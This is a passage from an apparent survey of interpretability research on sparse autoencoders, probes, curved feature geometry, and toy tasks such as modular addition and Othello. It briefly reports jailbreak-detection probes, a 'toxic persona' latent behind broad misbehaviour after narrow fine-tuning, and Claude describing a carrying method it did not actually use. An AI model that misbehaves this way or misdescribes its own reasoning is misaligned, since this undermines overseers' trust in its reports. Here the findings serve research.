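Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) varied the length of the list of features instead of the seed in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. If sparse autoencoders found such a set, a list long enough to contain it should stop changing in important ways as it grew.

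The first method adds a latent from a larger sparse autoencoder to a smaller one and checks how the reconstruction error changes. Suppose the activations are (3, 2) and the smaller autoencoder has one latent, which reconstructs them as (3, 0). The squared error is 4. Adding a latent that contributes (0, 2) reduces the error to 0, so the new latent supplies information the smaller autoencoder lacked. Adding a second copy of the existing latent instead gives (6, 0) and raises the error to 13, so the copy only repeats information the smaller autoencoder already had and should replace the original latent instead of being added alongside it.

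Leask and colleagues applied this method to eight autoencoders for a layer of GPT-2 Small, each with between 768 and 98,304 latents. The longer lists contained some latents that added new information and others that repeated known information. The shorter lists were therefore incomplete, as the missing London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet had already suggested. But some of the latents that repeated known information each resembled several latents from the shorter list, so they looked more like combinations of those latents than finer divisions of them.

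Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the latent directions of a first. It described each direction as a sum of a few simpler ones. A latent for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. These parts resembled the latents of smaller autoencoders. A small autoencoder can therefore miss some features, while a larger one learns combinations of simpler features, and there may be no size at which the set of latents is both complete and basic.

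However, Leask and colleagues' result shows only that latents can often be divided, not that the network itself divides them. A direction can be a sum of other directions even if the network treats the feature as a unit. Prieto and colleagues found that a small network placed "December" near "Christmas" because the words often occur together. A large network might have a feature for Einstein and place it near those for scientists and Germany for the same reason. The second autoencoder would still split its direction into these parts. To find out whether the network treats Einstein as a unit, a researcher would have to test whether later layers respond differently to Einstein than to the parts together.

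### The latent that misses "short"

Splitting a broad latent into narrower ones is fairly harmless if the narrow ones together cover every case. Absorption is worse, because a latent that seems to represent a broad feature has unintended exceptions. Chanin and others (2024) introduced the term in *A is for Absorption*. They found a latent that activated on words starting with S, except "short", which had its own latent.

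The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the network stores "starts with S" along the direction (1, 0) and everything else about the word "short" along (0, 1). Then "snake" has the activations (1, 0), and "short" has (1, 1). The table compares two autoencoders that both reconstruct these activations perfectly.

| Word | Activations | Faithful S latent | Faithful "short" latent | S latent after absorption | "Short" latent after absorption |
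|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| snake | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| short | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| cat | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After absorption, the "short" latent has the direction (0.71, 0.71), so it also encodes the first letter. On the word "short", the sum of the latents falls from 2 to 1.41, which reduces the penalty. If x and y are the two activations, the encoder can easily learn the exception by computing the S latent as ReLU(x − y), which is 1 for "snake" and 0 for "short".

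The red circle example required an extra latent for the combination, but this one does not, because "short" always starts with S and so the specific latent never has to appear without the general feature. The same incentive exists whenever one feature implies another, as with dogs and animals, or Paris and cities.

In this example, the network still stores the first letter of "short" exactly as it stores that of "snake". A linear probe that reads x would find it in both words. But a researcher who ablated the S latent would see no effect on "short" and might conclude that the network doesn't use the first letter of that word. A list of the latent's strongest examples wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they would all start with S.

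Chanin and others found absorption in hundreds of autoencoders, and changing the total number of latents or the number active at once didn't solve the problem. Matryoshka autoencoders are one attempt to reduce it. More training data doesn't seem to be enough, since Ghosh and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on less text often showed less absorption than those trained on 500 million tokens.

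Retraining wouldn't necessarily reveal absorption either. The training objective favors silencing the S latent on "short" in every run, so the same error could appear in all of them. A latent that reappears across seeds is more trustworthy than one that doesn't, but that doesn't prove it matches a feature of the network.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

None of these tests examines the part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to describe. The ordinary autoencoders in Korznikov and colleagues' study left about 15 per cent of the variance unexplained in Gemma and about 20 per cent in Llama. Losing this much can make a model's predictions noticeably worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

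Some researchers call this residual error dark matter. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark used a linear formula to predict it from the original activations. They could predict about half of the error itself and over 90 per cent of the variation in its size, which would be impossible if the error were random noise.

Several different faults would produce a predictable error. Suppose the activations are (4, 3).

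- If every latent is 10 per cent too weak, the reconstruction is (3.6, 2.7) and the error is (0.4, 0.3), which is always a tenth of the activations.
- If the list has no latent for the second dimension, the reconstruction is (4, 0) and the error is (0, 3), which is also a linear function of the activations.
- If a latent switches on only above a threshold of 1, a feature with the value 0.9 leaves an error of 0.9, while one with the value 1.1 leaves none. No linear formula can describe this jump exactly.

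Researchers can address the first two faults by correcting the strength of the latents or adding more of them, but the nonlinear part of the error is harder to remove. Engels and his co-authors found signs that this part contained fewer missing features than the linear part, and they suggest that the autoencoder itself introduces some of it. It still affected the network's performance, contributing to the rise in loss roughly in proportion to its size. They also found that the passages larger autoencoders reconstructed poorly were mostly the same ones that gave smaller autoencoders trouble.

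A researcher who explains an answer through latents should therefore check how much of the effect passes through the part the latents leave unexplained. This matters more when the explanation covers several layers, because these errors can accumulate, which Shi and colleagues list among the method's documented failures.

### Probes, prompts and other simple methods

If a latent is the network's feature for some concept, it should be good at detecting that concept and useful for steering the network. Researchers have compared latents with simpler methods on both tasks.

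A linear probe learns from labelled examples and can choose any direction, while a sparse autoencoder has to fix its directions without knowing the task, so a direct comparison would be unfair to the autoencoder. Kantamneni and others (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, therefore looked for conditions that should favour latents. They trained probes with few examples, very unequal classes or wrong labels, or tested them on data unlike the training data. Meaningful latents should help here, because a probe that can only combine plausible concepts has fewer ways to learn accidental patterns.

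Sparse autoencoder latents outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods and choosing the most promising method for each dataset didn't consistently improve the results. Latents also seemed useful for finding faulty labels and misleading correlations, but Kantamneni and others then achieved similar results without them.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025, in *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks* (Smith and others). They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including jailbreaks unlike the training examples. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on these. A single autoencoder latent couldn't fit the training data well, and a probe on about 20 latents fitted it but did worse on the new kinds of request. The team decided to prioritize sparse autoencoders less.

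AxBench (Wu and others, 2025) compared methods for steering two Gemma models and for detecting concepts in them. For steering, asking the model in the prompt worked best, followed by further training. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either task. One of the best detection methods was to subtract the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it.

The steering results were poor partly because of how latents were chosen. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) point out that a latent that responds to a concept in the input may have little effect on the output. When they chose latents by their effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with some methods that use labelled data. *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* is another reply to AxBench.

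It is also unclear how much we can learn about the network from these comparisons. A prompt may steer a model better than any change to its activations, even if every latent matches a real feature. Detection is more relevant, because a latent for harmful intent that misses many harmful requests captures at best part of how the model represents them.

Sparse autoencoders look better when nobody knows in advance what to search for, as Peng and others (2025) argue in *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. Researchers need labels to train a probe, but a list of latents can suggest concepts they had not thought to label. Wang and others (2025), mainly at OpenAI, used latents to compare a model before and after narrow training that had made it misbehave in many unrelated situations. They found a "toxic persona" latent that strongly controlled this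 behaviour, although nobody had trained the autoencoder to find that concept.

Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to suggest hypotheses about collections of text, such as what makes a headline popular. For this purpose, the latents only need to describe the texts. A latent for surprising headlines could be useful even if the network that supplied the activations never uses it as a unit, so success here isn't evidence about the network.

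### Which failures count against a fixed list

Absorption is a failure of the autoencoder. In the example of "short", the network stores two separate features and a probe can read both, but the autoencoder fails to show one of them because this lowers its penalty. The poor results on artificial data also come from the autoencoders, since the true features existed and one design could find nearly all of them. The results for random networks and nearly fixed directions mainly show that a set of scores is unreliable, and they leave open whether a particular latent is real.

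The best evidence against a fixed list of basic features comes from comparing sparse autoencoders of different sizes. Small ones miss information, while large ones contain latents that break down into latents from smaller ones, and nobody has found a size that avoids both problems. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that suits the task, and are unsure whether a canonical set of features exists. Even if a network had such a set, the sparsity penalty would favour latents that combine its features, so a better training method might still find it.

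It isn't yet clear what seed instability means. If a network uses a small region of its activation space but no axes in that region matter more than others, different runs will divide it differently because no division is correct. But runs would also differ if some axes did matter more and the autoencoder's training got stuck before reaching them. The unexplained residue is also ambiguous, because it could be rare features missing from the list or something that no list of directions can describe. Paulo and Belrose mention one such possibility, that some features aren't single directions and so each run splits them differently.

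## Concepts stored as curves and surfaces

Researchers usually use linear probes, steering and sparse autoencoders to look for single directions. This makes sense if networks store concepts as directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its weak form is that some concepts are directions, and its strong form is that all of them are.

The strong form would be false if a network used even one concept that it stored in a shape no single direction can capture. Refuting the weak form would require explaining away every good example of a direction, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. That seems unlikely, so the main dispute is about the strong form.

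### Days and months in a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported the best-known candidate for a counterexample. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, another open language model, the days of the week and the months each lie on a circle in calendar order.

Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders. Each latent has only one direction, so an autoencoder tends to cover a circle with several latents that point in similar directions. The researchers grouped such latents, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results.

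A two-dimensional pattern can still consist of two ordinary features. Engels and colleagues call it reducible if its parts are independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never occur together, as with breeds of dog. To test for independence, they rotate the axes and calculate how much knowing one coordinate narrows down the other. On a circle, it does so a lot at every angle, because each value of one coordinate leaves at most two possible values of the other.

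The test for parts that never occur together uses

M = max P( |v · f + c| < 0.1s )

Here f is the feature's value for an input, v is a direction, c is a constant and s is the typical size of v · f + c. M is the largest share of inputs for which a single choice of v and c makes v · f + c close to zero. If seven equally common breeds each had their own direction, the value along the poodle direction would be zero for the other six, so M would be at least 6/7, or 86 per cent. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, no line passes close to more than two of them, so M is 2/7, or 29 per cent.

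Among 1,000 groups of latents from GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score that combined the two tests. These tests describe only the activations, so they can't show whether a model uses the circles.

Engels and colleagues asked models 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give.

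In Mistral and Llama, the researchers then moved the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the circle does affect the output. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answers suggested that it uses the point's angle to determine the day.

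### Two days after Saturday

If the days of the week lie on a circle, a network could add days by rotating. Neighbouring days are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart, so if Monday is at 0 degrees, Saturday is at about 257.1. Adding two days to Saturday means rotating another 102.9 degrees, to 360, which is Monday again.

In coordinates, Saturday is (−0.22, −0.97). A rotation by the angle θ turns the point (x, y) into

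(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ)

For θ = 102.9 degrees, the cosine is −0.22 and the sine is 0.97, so the result is Monday's position, (1, 0), apart from rounding. The same rotation works across the end of the week without a special rule.

Small networks trained only on modular addition can work roughly like this, but at least one large language model doesn't. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B has the circles but answers such questions with ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, it calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 to February.

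The best evidence comes from copying the internal result of a months question into an unrelated addition problem. Llama then gave the predicted sum in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. Sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both stand for September and a rotation around a circle of months would have given the same result for each.

The addition uses circles, but they represent numbers and repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, among other periods, instead of every 7 or 12. It relies heavily on just 28 neurons in one layer, and removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent.

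These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, whose interventions showed that models read the starting day from the circle but did not show that models add by rotating it. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so Mistral may use a different method.

### Counting the characters in a line

A curve can also represent a quantity that people would normally put on a straight line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026, first released by Anthropic in October 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters it has used since the last line break, although it receives tokens rather than individual letters.

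Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each value of this count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95 per cent of its variance took six dimensions. A linear probe still explained 98.5 per cent of the variance in the count. A probe can work this well even when the model doesn't store the count along one direction, if the curve rises steadily in one direction while it twists in the others, like a spiral staircase.

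Because the curve twists, a direction can respond most strongly to a particular count, such as 42. If the counts lay on a straight line, the reading along any direction could only rise or fall steadily, so it would be strongest at one end of the line. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would also allow the strongest response to be at 42, but would take up 150 dimensions.

The model stores the line's width on a similar curve. Attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, rotate one curve so it lines up with the other when a certain number of characters remain. Together, several heads with different offsets give a precise estimate of the remaining space.

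Removing the six dimensions mainly hurt the model's ability to predict line breaks. In one test sentence, the next word was "aluminum", which didn't fit on the line. Replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model started a new line. The model therefore uses the curve in deciding whether to start one.

### Steering along a curve

If a concept lies on a curve, adding a fixed direction can push the activations to values they never normally take. Suppose a network stores three positions of an object as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A straight path from the first to the last passes through (0, 0), which isn't the middle position or anything else the network has learned to handle. A path along the half circle passes through all three positions.

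Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* demonstrates this with mountain car, a simple simulation in which a car has to get out of a valley. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) give the technical details in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They trained a small network to predict the next video frame from the previous frame and a push to the left or right. The network's activations for different positions of the car formed a curve.

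The researchers then moved the activations from one position to another in 20 steps. When they followed a straight path, the predicted frames showed the car blurred or in an ambiguous place, and then it suddenly jumped to its destination. When they followed the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. A single steering direction couldn't control the car's position properly, even though position is a single number.

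Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with questions about days, months, letters and ages. They measured how far the steered outputs were from the model's normal outputs, so lower scores are better.

| Concept | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

They also worked backwards from the output, searching for activations that would make it change naturally. The resulting paths were closer to the curve than straight paths were, but the match was far from perfect.

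Other experiments also suggest that models store some concepts as curves. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), researchers steered a language model's numerical predictions from an average near 300 towards 700. Steering along a straight path made the predictions much too spread out by the time their average reached 500, while steering along a curved path kept the spread about right. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that, with artificial data, the advantage of nonlinear steering grew as the data became more curved.

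### How an autoencoder breaks up a curve

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a curve well even when the curve isn't visible in any single latent. Suppose a concept moves along a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Two latents, one for each end, can reconstruct every point in between, but the midpoint, (0.71, 0.71), requires a value of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total. A third latent that points at the midpoint can reconstruct it with a value of 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours adding latents along the curve, each covering a short stretch, much as it favoured a separate latent for red circles.

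In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested five autoencoder designs on Llama-3.1-8B. The autoencoders spread each manifold (a smooth curve or surface) over many partly redundant latents, whereas ideally a small fixed group would describe the whole manifold. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they became active once every ten years, and others responded to the decade.

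The descriptions of such latents can be very misleading. Goodfire found a curve for words that rhyme more or less closely with "-ore", running from "door" through "car" to "wire". The descriptions of the latents that reconstruct it never mention rhyme, and instead include words beginning with "Hor", statistical correlation, human evolution and the names of parties in legal opinions.

Like Paulo and Belrose, Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the differences between autoencoders trained from different random weights. They may be right, but the divisions aren't always arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents for the character count in Claude, and similar latents in autoencoders of other sizes.

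Researchers can sometimes reconstruct a curve or surface that is split across several latents by checking which latents tend to be active together and which almost never are. Bhalla and colleagues recovered curves and surfaces for temperature and colour this way, and discovered one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They consider the method unreliable, though, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

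### One curve or many directions?

Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that curved features are compatible with the most important part of the linear representation hypothesis. He calls a representation linear if features combine by addition and become stronger by scaling. Under this definition, a curve can be a continuous collection of directions, each with a fixed meaning. He wrote that researchers would have to start over if addition and scaling failed.

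This reply preserves much of the existing work, because a probe for "Tuesday" can still find a direction, but it requires dropping the claim that every concept has only one dimension. It also makes the two descriptions hard to tell apart, since seven directions arranged in a circle look much like seven points on a continuous curve.

If the circle is continuous, points between Tuesday and Wednesday should occur in ordinary use and stand for something in between, such as Olah's example of midnight on Tuesday. Engels and colleagues had found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early" moved the representation of a day towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next.

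Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea more thoroughly, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They also found shifts for the time of day, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and steered its representation of the day halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Steering by the same amount in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. The model evidently stores the time of day, but not as positions between the days on the circle.

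Sentences that leave the day uncertain don't fill the gaps between days either. In sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre. In ordinary web text, the days formed seven separate clusters after the researchers removed the shift that the preceding words caused for all seven.

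When Gupta and colleagues steered around the circle in equal steps in an early layer, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Wurgaft and colleagues saw smooth changes when they steered in a late layer, close to the output. Seven directions in a circular order therefore seem to describe weekdays better.

This may not hold for other concepts. Weekdays are discrete, so there is little for the gaps between them to represent. But most character counts fall between the peaks of the ten character-count latents, and these counts are common in ordinary text. A curve accounts for these intermediate counts, which a list of ten separate directions would leave out.

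### Information in combinations of features

A more radical possibility is that networks store information in combinations of features that a sum of directions can't describe. For example, "surprise" means something different next to "birthday" than next to "diagnosis". In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) looked for such effects in OpenLLaMA-3B by training an additional component to predict an autoencoder's errors from its latents, using both weighted sums and products of pairs. A product is zero unless both latents are active, so it can represent what the two mean together.

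The component reduced the error by 23 per cent, but the products accounted for only 4.5 per cent of the correction. In a version that trained everything together, the weighted sums alone reduced the damage to the model's predictions by 50.9 per cent, and adding the products raised this to 51.9 per cent. Claflin also found that changing one combined feature affected formal and emotional words in a way that wasn't additive (p = 0.027). The evidence is weak because it comes from one layer of one model and a few selected features. Even a real combination could have its own direction, so the result doesn't refute the strong form of the hypothesis.

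### Familiar concepts in unfamiliar shapes

The models arrange the days of the week in a circle across many neurons. Anyone listing in advance what a network needs for calendar questions would have included the day of the week, but they would probably have expected one neuron for each day, or a single neuron that counts from 1 to 7. A designer can therefore be right about the concept and still fail to find it because they are looking for the wrong shape.

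## Networks trained on tasks with a known solution

Nobody can list in advance every feature a language model should have. When a search for a feature fails, the model might lack it, represent it in an unexpected form, or not need it. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers train networks on tasks that a short program could solve. They can list the program's variables before examining the network, then check whether the network represents and uses them. If the task is small enough, they can test every possible input.

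A task can have several good solutions, so a network without the expected variables may be using a different method that works just as well.

### Addition on a clock

Modular addition wraps around, so 8 + 6 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. The obvious program adds the numbers and subtracts 12 if the total is 12 or more.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind language models, had learned a different method. They trained it on sums that wrap around at 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number had its own input unit, as each person did in Hinton's family trees, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

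The network places the numbers on a circle and adds them as angles:

1. Multiply each number by an angle w, and look up the sine and cosine of the results.
2. Combine these to get the sine and cosine of the summed angle.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

Step 2 relies on two trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

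sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

On a 12-hour clock with w = 30 degrees, 8 is at (−0.5, −0.87) and 6 is at (−1, 0). The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which is the position of 2. But 2 scores 1 and its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87, so a little noise could change the result. Adding a second circle, on which each step covers 150 degrees, increases 2's lead over them.

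| Possible answer | Score with 30° steps | Score with 150° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With 113 numbers, a single circle with the smallest possible steps would separate the correct answer from its neighbours by less than 0.002. The trained network used five circles, with neighbouring numbers about 45 to 166 degrees apart.

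The evidence for this account is unusually complete. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 each closely followed a short formula based on one of the five circles. When Nanda and colleagues replaced these neurons' activations with the formulas' values, the loss rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five circles from the output scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. When they removed from the neurons' activations the ten directions that carry the circles' sines and cosines, the network did worse than random guessing.

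Most of these neurons therefore have one role, the network uses them, and the list of five circles is nearly complete. But a designer listing the variables in advance would probably have included the total and whether it exceeds 112, and would not have thought of five circles.

The network memorised the training pairs before it learned this method, so at first it answered all of them correctly but failed on new ones. The circles formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, but performance on new pairs stayed poor until weight decay removed the memorised answers. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar constraint only ever memorised the training pairs. A network could therefore answer those pairs correctly with either of two completely different internal structures.

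### Averaging instead of rotating

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the Clock and described another, the Pizza, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 8 + 6 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint lies in the direction of 7, at 210 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 420 degrees, which is the same as 60, the position of 2. For 2 + 0, the midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 30 degrees, and doubling that angle also gives 60. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc.

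The score for an answer c is now

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where the first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The method fails if the two numbers lie opposite each other. The pairs 1 and 7, and 2 and 8, both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10.

Zhong and colleagues used this weakness as a test. They removed all but one of the circles from a network that seemed to use the Pizza. The network's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it failed completely at particular differences between a and b, as the formula predicts. With three circles it reached 91.4 per cent, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A network that seemed to use the Clock didn't fail in this pattern.

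The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, whereas the Clock requires multiplication, which a transformer can do with attention. When the researchers gradually increased the strength of attention, the networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock. However, only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in clear circles. Some of the others used lines or more complicated curves, whose algorithms the researchers left for later study.

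Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the difference between the Clock and Pizza networks was largely an illusion. That difference had seemed to be evidence against the hope that different training runs produce the same features. They downloaded the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the total input to each neuron before its ReLU. In both networks, the inputs to neurons that shared a circle formed a disc, which matches the averaging in the Pizza. The Clock would have put the points on the edge of a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, and the researchers concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

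If they are right, the 2023 ablations still support the circles and the final scores, but not the account of how attention turns the circles into those scores.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) go further and claim that all these networks share one strategy. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on it, and only the correct answer is in every group.

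Whether two runs learn the same features therefore depends on the level of detail, since they may share the strategy but use different circles. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), circles compete within each neuron during training, and the random starting weights determine which one wins. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) adds that a network with only one neuron can end up with a mixture of circles, so training on this task doesn't guarantee one circle per neuron. The general method also appears outside small transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric structure in an image generator that had learned to add numbers represented by pictures.

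### Mine or yours

In the game Othello, two players place black and white pieces on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own. The trapped pieces then change colour. Any sensible program for finding legal moves would keep track of the board, so the intended features are the states of the 64 squares.

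In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from 20 million random Othello games. The training data did not include the board or the rules, yet the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time in every layer, not much better than the 27 per cent for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form.

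Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes could tell whether each Othello piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with about 75 per cent when the probes had to tell whether it was black or white.

Such a small change can matter so much because converting one description into the other requires multiplication, even for someone who knows whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for the current player's piece and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The piece is black if the product of m and t is 1.

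| Player to move | Piece | m | t | m × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| White | White | 1 | −1 | −1 |

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of m and t. If the four cases are equally common, any such sum has the same average for black and white pieces, so the probe can't separate the colours, even though the network stores everything needed to work them out. In Othello-GPT, the probe probably reached 75 per cent partly because it could still recognise empty squares. The probe with a hidden layer succeeded because it could multiply m by t, and its success made a simple code look complicated.

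A failed probe is evidence only that the network lacks the variable the probe was trained to find, and the network may still hold the same information in another variable. If researchers had tried only linear probes for black and white, they might reasonably have concluded that Othello-GPT had no accurate record of the board.

The relative description also suits the task better because the rules are the same for both players. A network that labels pieces "mine" and "yours" can use one set of weights to find legal moves for either player. Hinton's family-tree network similarly used one set of rules for both families.

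Both teams showed that the network uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of one piece in that representation by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. The network's predictions for the altered board then had an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Li and colleagues' more complicated intervention had averaged 0.12 errors. It also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, so the network wasn't just recalling similar positions from training.

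Still, the network's representation of the board doesn't explain everything it does. In the second half of a game, the network often computed all the legal moves before the layer where probes could first read the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler rules are sometimes enough when few squares are empty. The network also, unexpectedly, represents which pieces have just changed colour.

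A smaller version of the network shows why findings from probes need support from interventions. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer network played legal moves about 95 per cent of the time and represented the board linearly, but did not use that information to choose moves, while a four-layer version did.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the training with several larger types of network, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and also concluded that they learn to represent the board. It is less clear how the networks compute this representation. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looked for neurons that follow short rules about the pieces on particular squares. Its results suggest that the network might use many local rules instead of the single procedure a programmer would write.

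### Adding 36 and 59

Language models also learn arithmetic, and the intended method is the one people learn at school. To add 36 and 59, a person adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down 5, carries 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The variables are the digits and the carried 1.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and others (2025) at Anthropic used transcoders to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this sum. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the total at around 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the answer ends in 5. Since 95 is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5, the two results together give the answer.

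When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1. It had presumably learned this explanation from texts about arithmetic, but learned to calculate by predicting answers. A model's own description of its method is therefore weak evidence about its internal variables. The tracing could also have missed a carrying step, because transcoders only approximate the model.

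In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and others found that language models use a less orderly method for arithmetic, a "bag of heuristics" in which many neurons each recognise a simple pattern and raise the scores of certain answers. For example, they classified one neuron in a late layer as responding to results between 4 and 6. The numbers it promotes most are "5", "005" and "05", but its top ten also includes 948 and 891, which have no obvious connection to 5.

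Combining such rules can still give an exact answer. Suppose that for 47 + 35, one neuron supports every answer from 75 to 90, and another supports every answer that ends in 2. Both support the correct answer, 82, while 72 and 85 each get support from only one.

These heuristics differ less from an algorithm than the paper's title suggests. In the modular addition networks, each neuron also supports a group of possible answers, and the correct one emerges only when many neurons combine. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B also adds with circles. A neuron that reads one point on its circle with a period of 10 would look like a rule for answers with a particular last digit. A list of heuristics and a trigonometric formula could therefore describe the same neurons, though nobody has shown that they always do.

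A general procedure should work for any sum of the same length, even with unfamiliar numbers, while a collection of rules may fail on some. Researchers could test which a model has by using the neurons' rules to predict which sums it will get wrong.

### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict very accurately without the variables that a scientist would use. Vafa and others tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They used Newton's laws to simulate planets orbiting a sun, then trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of the planets' positions. The transformer predicted future positions accurately.

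According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

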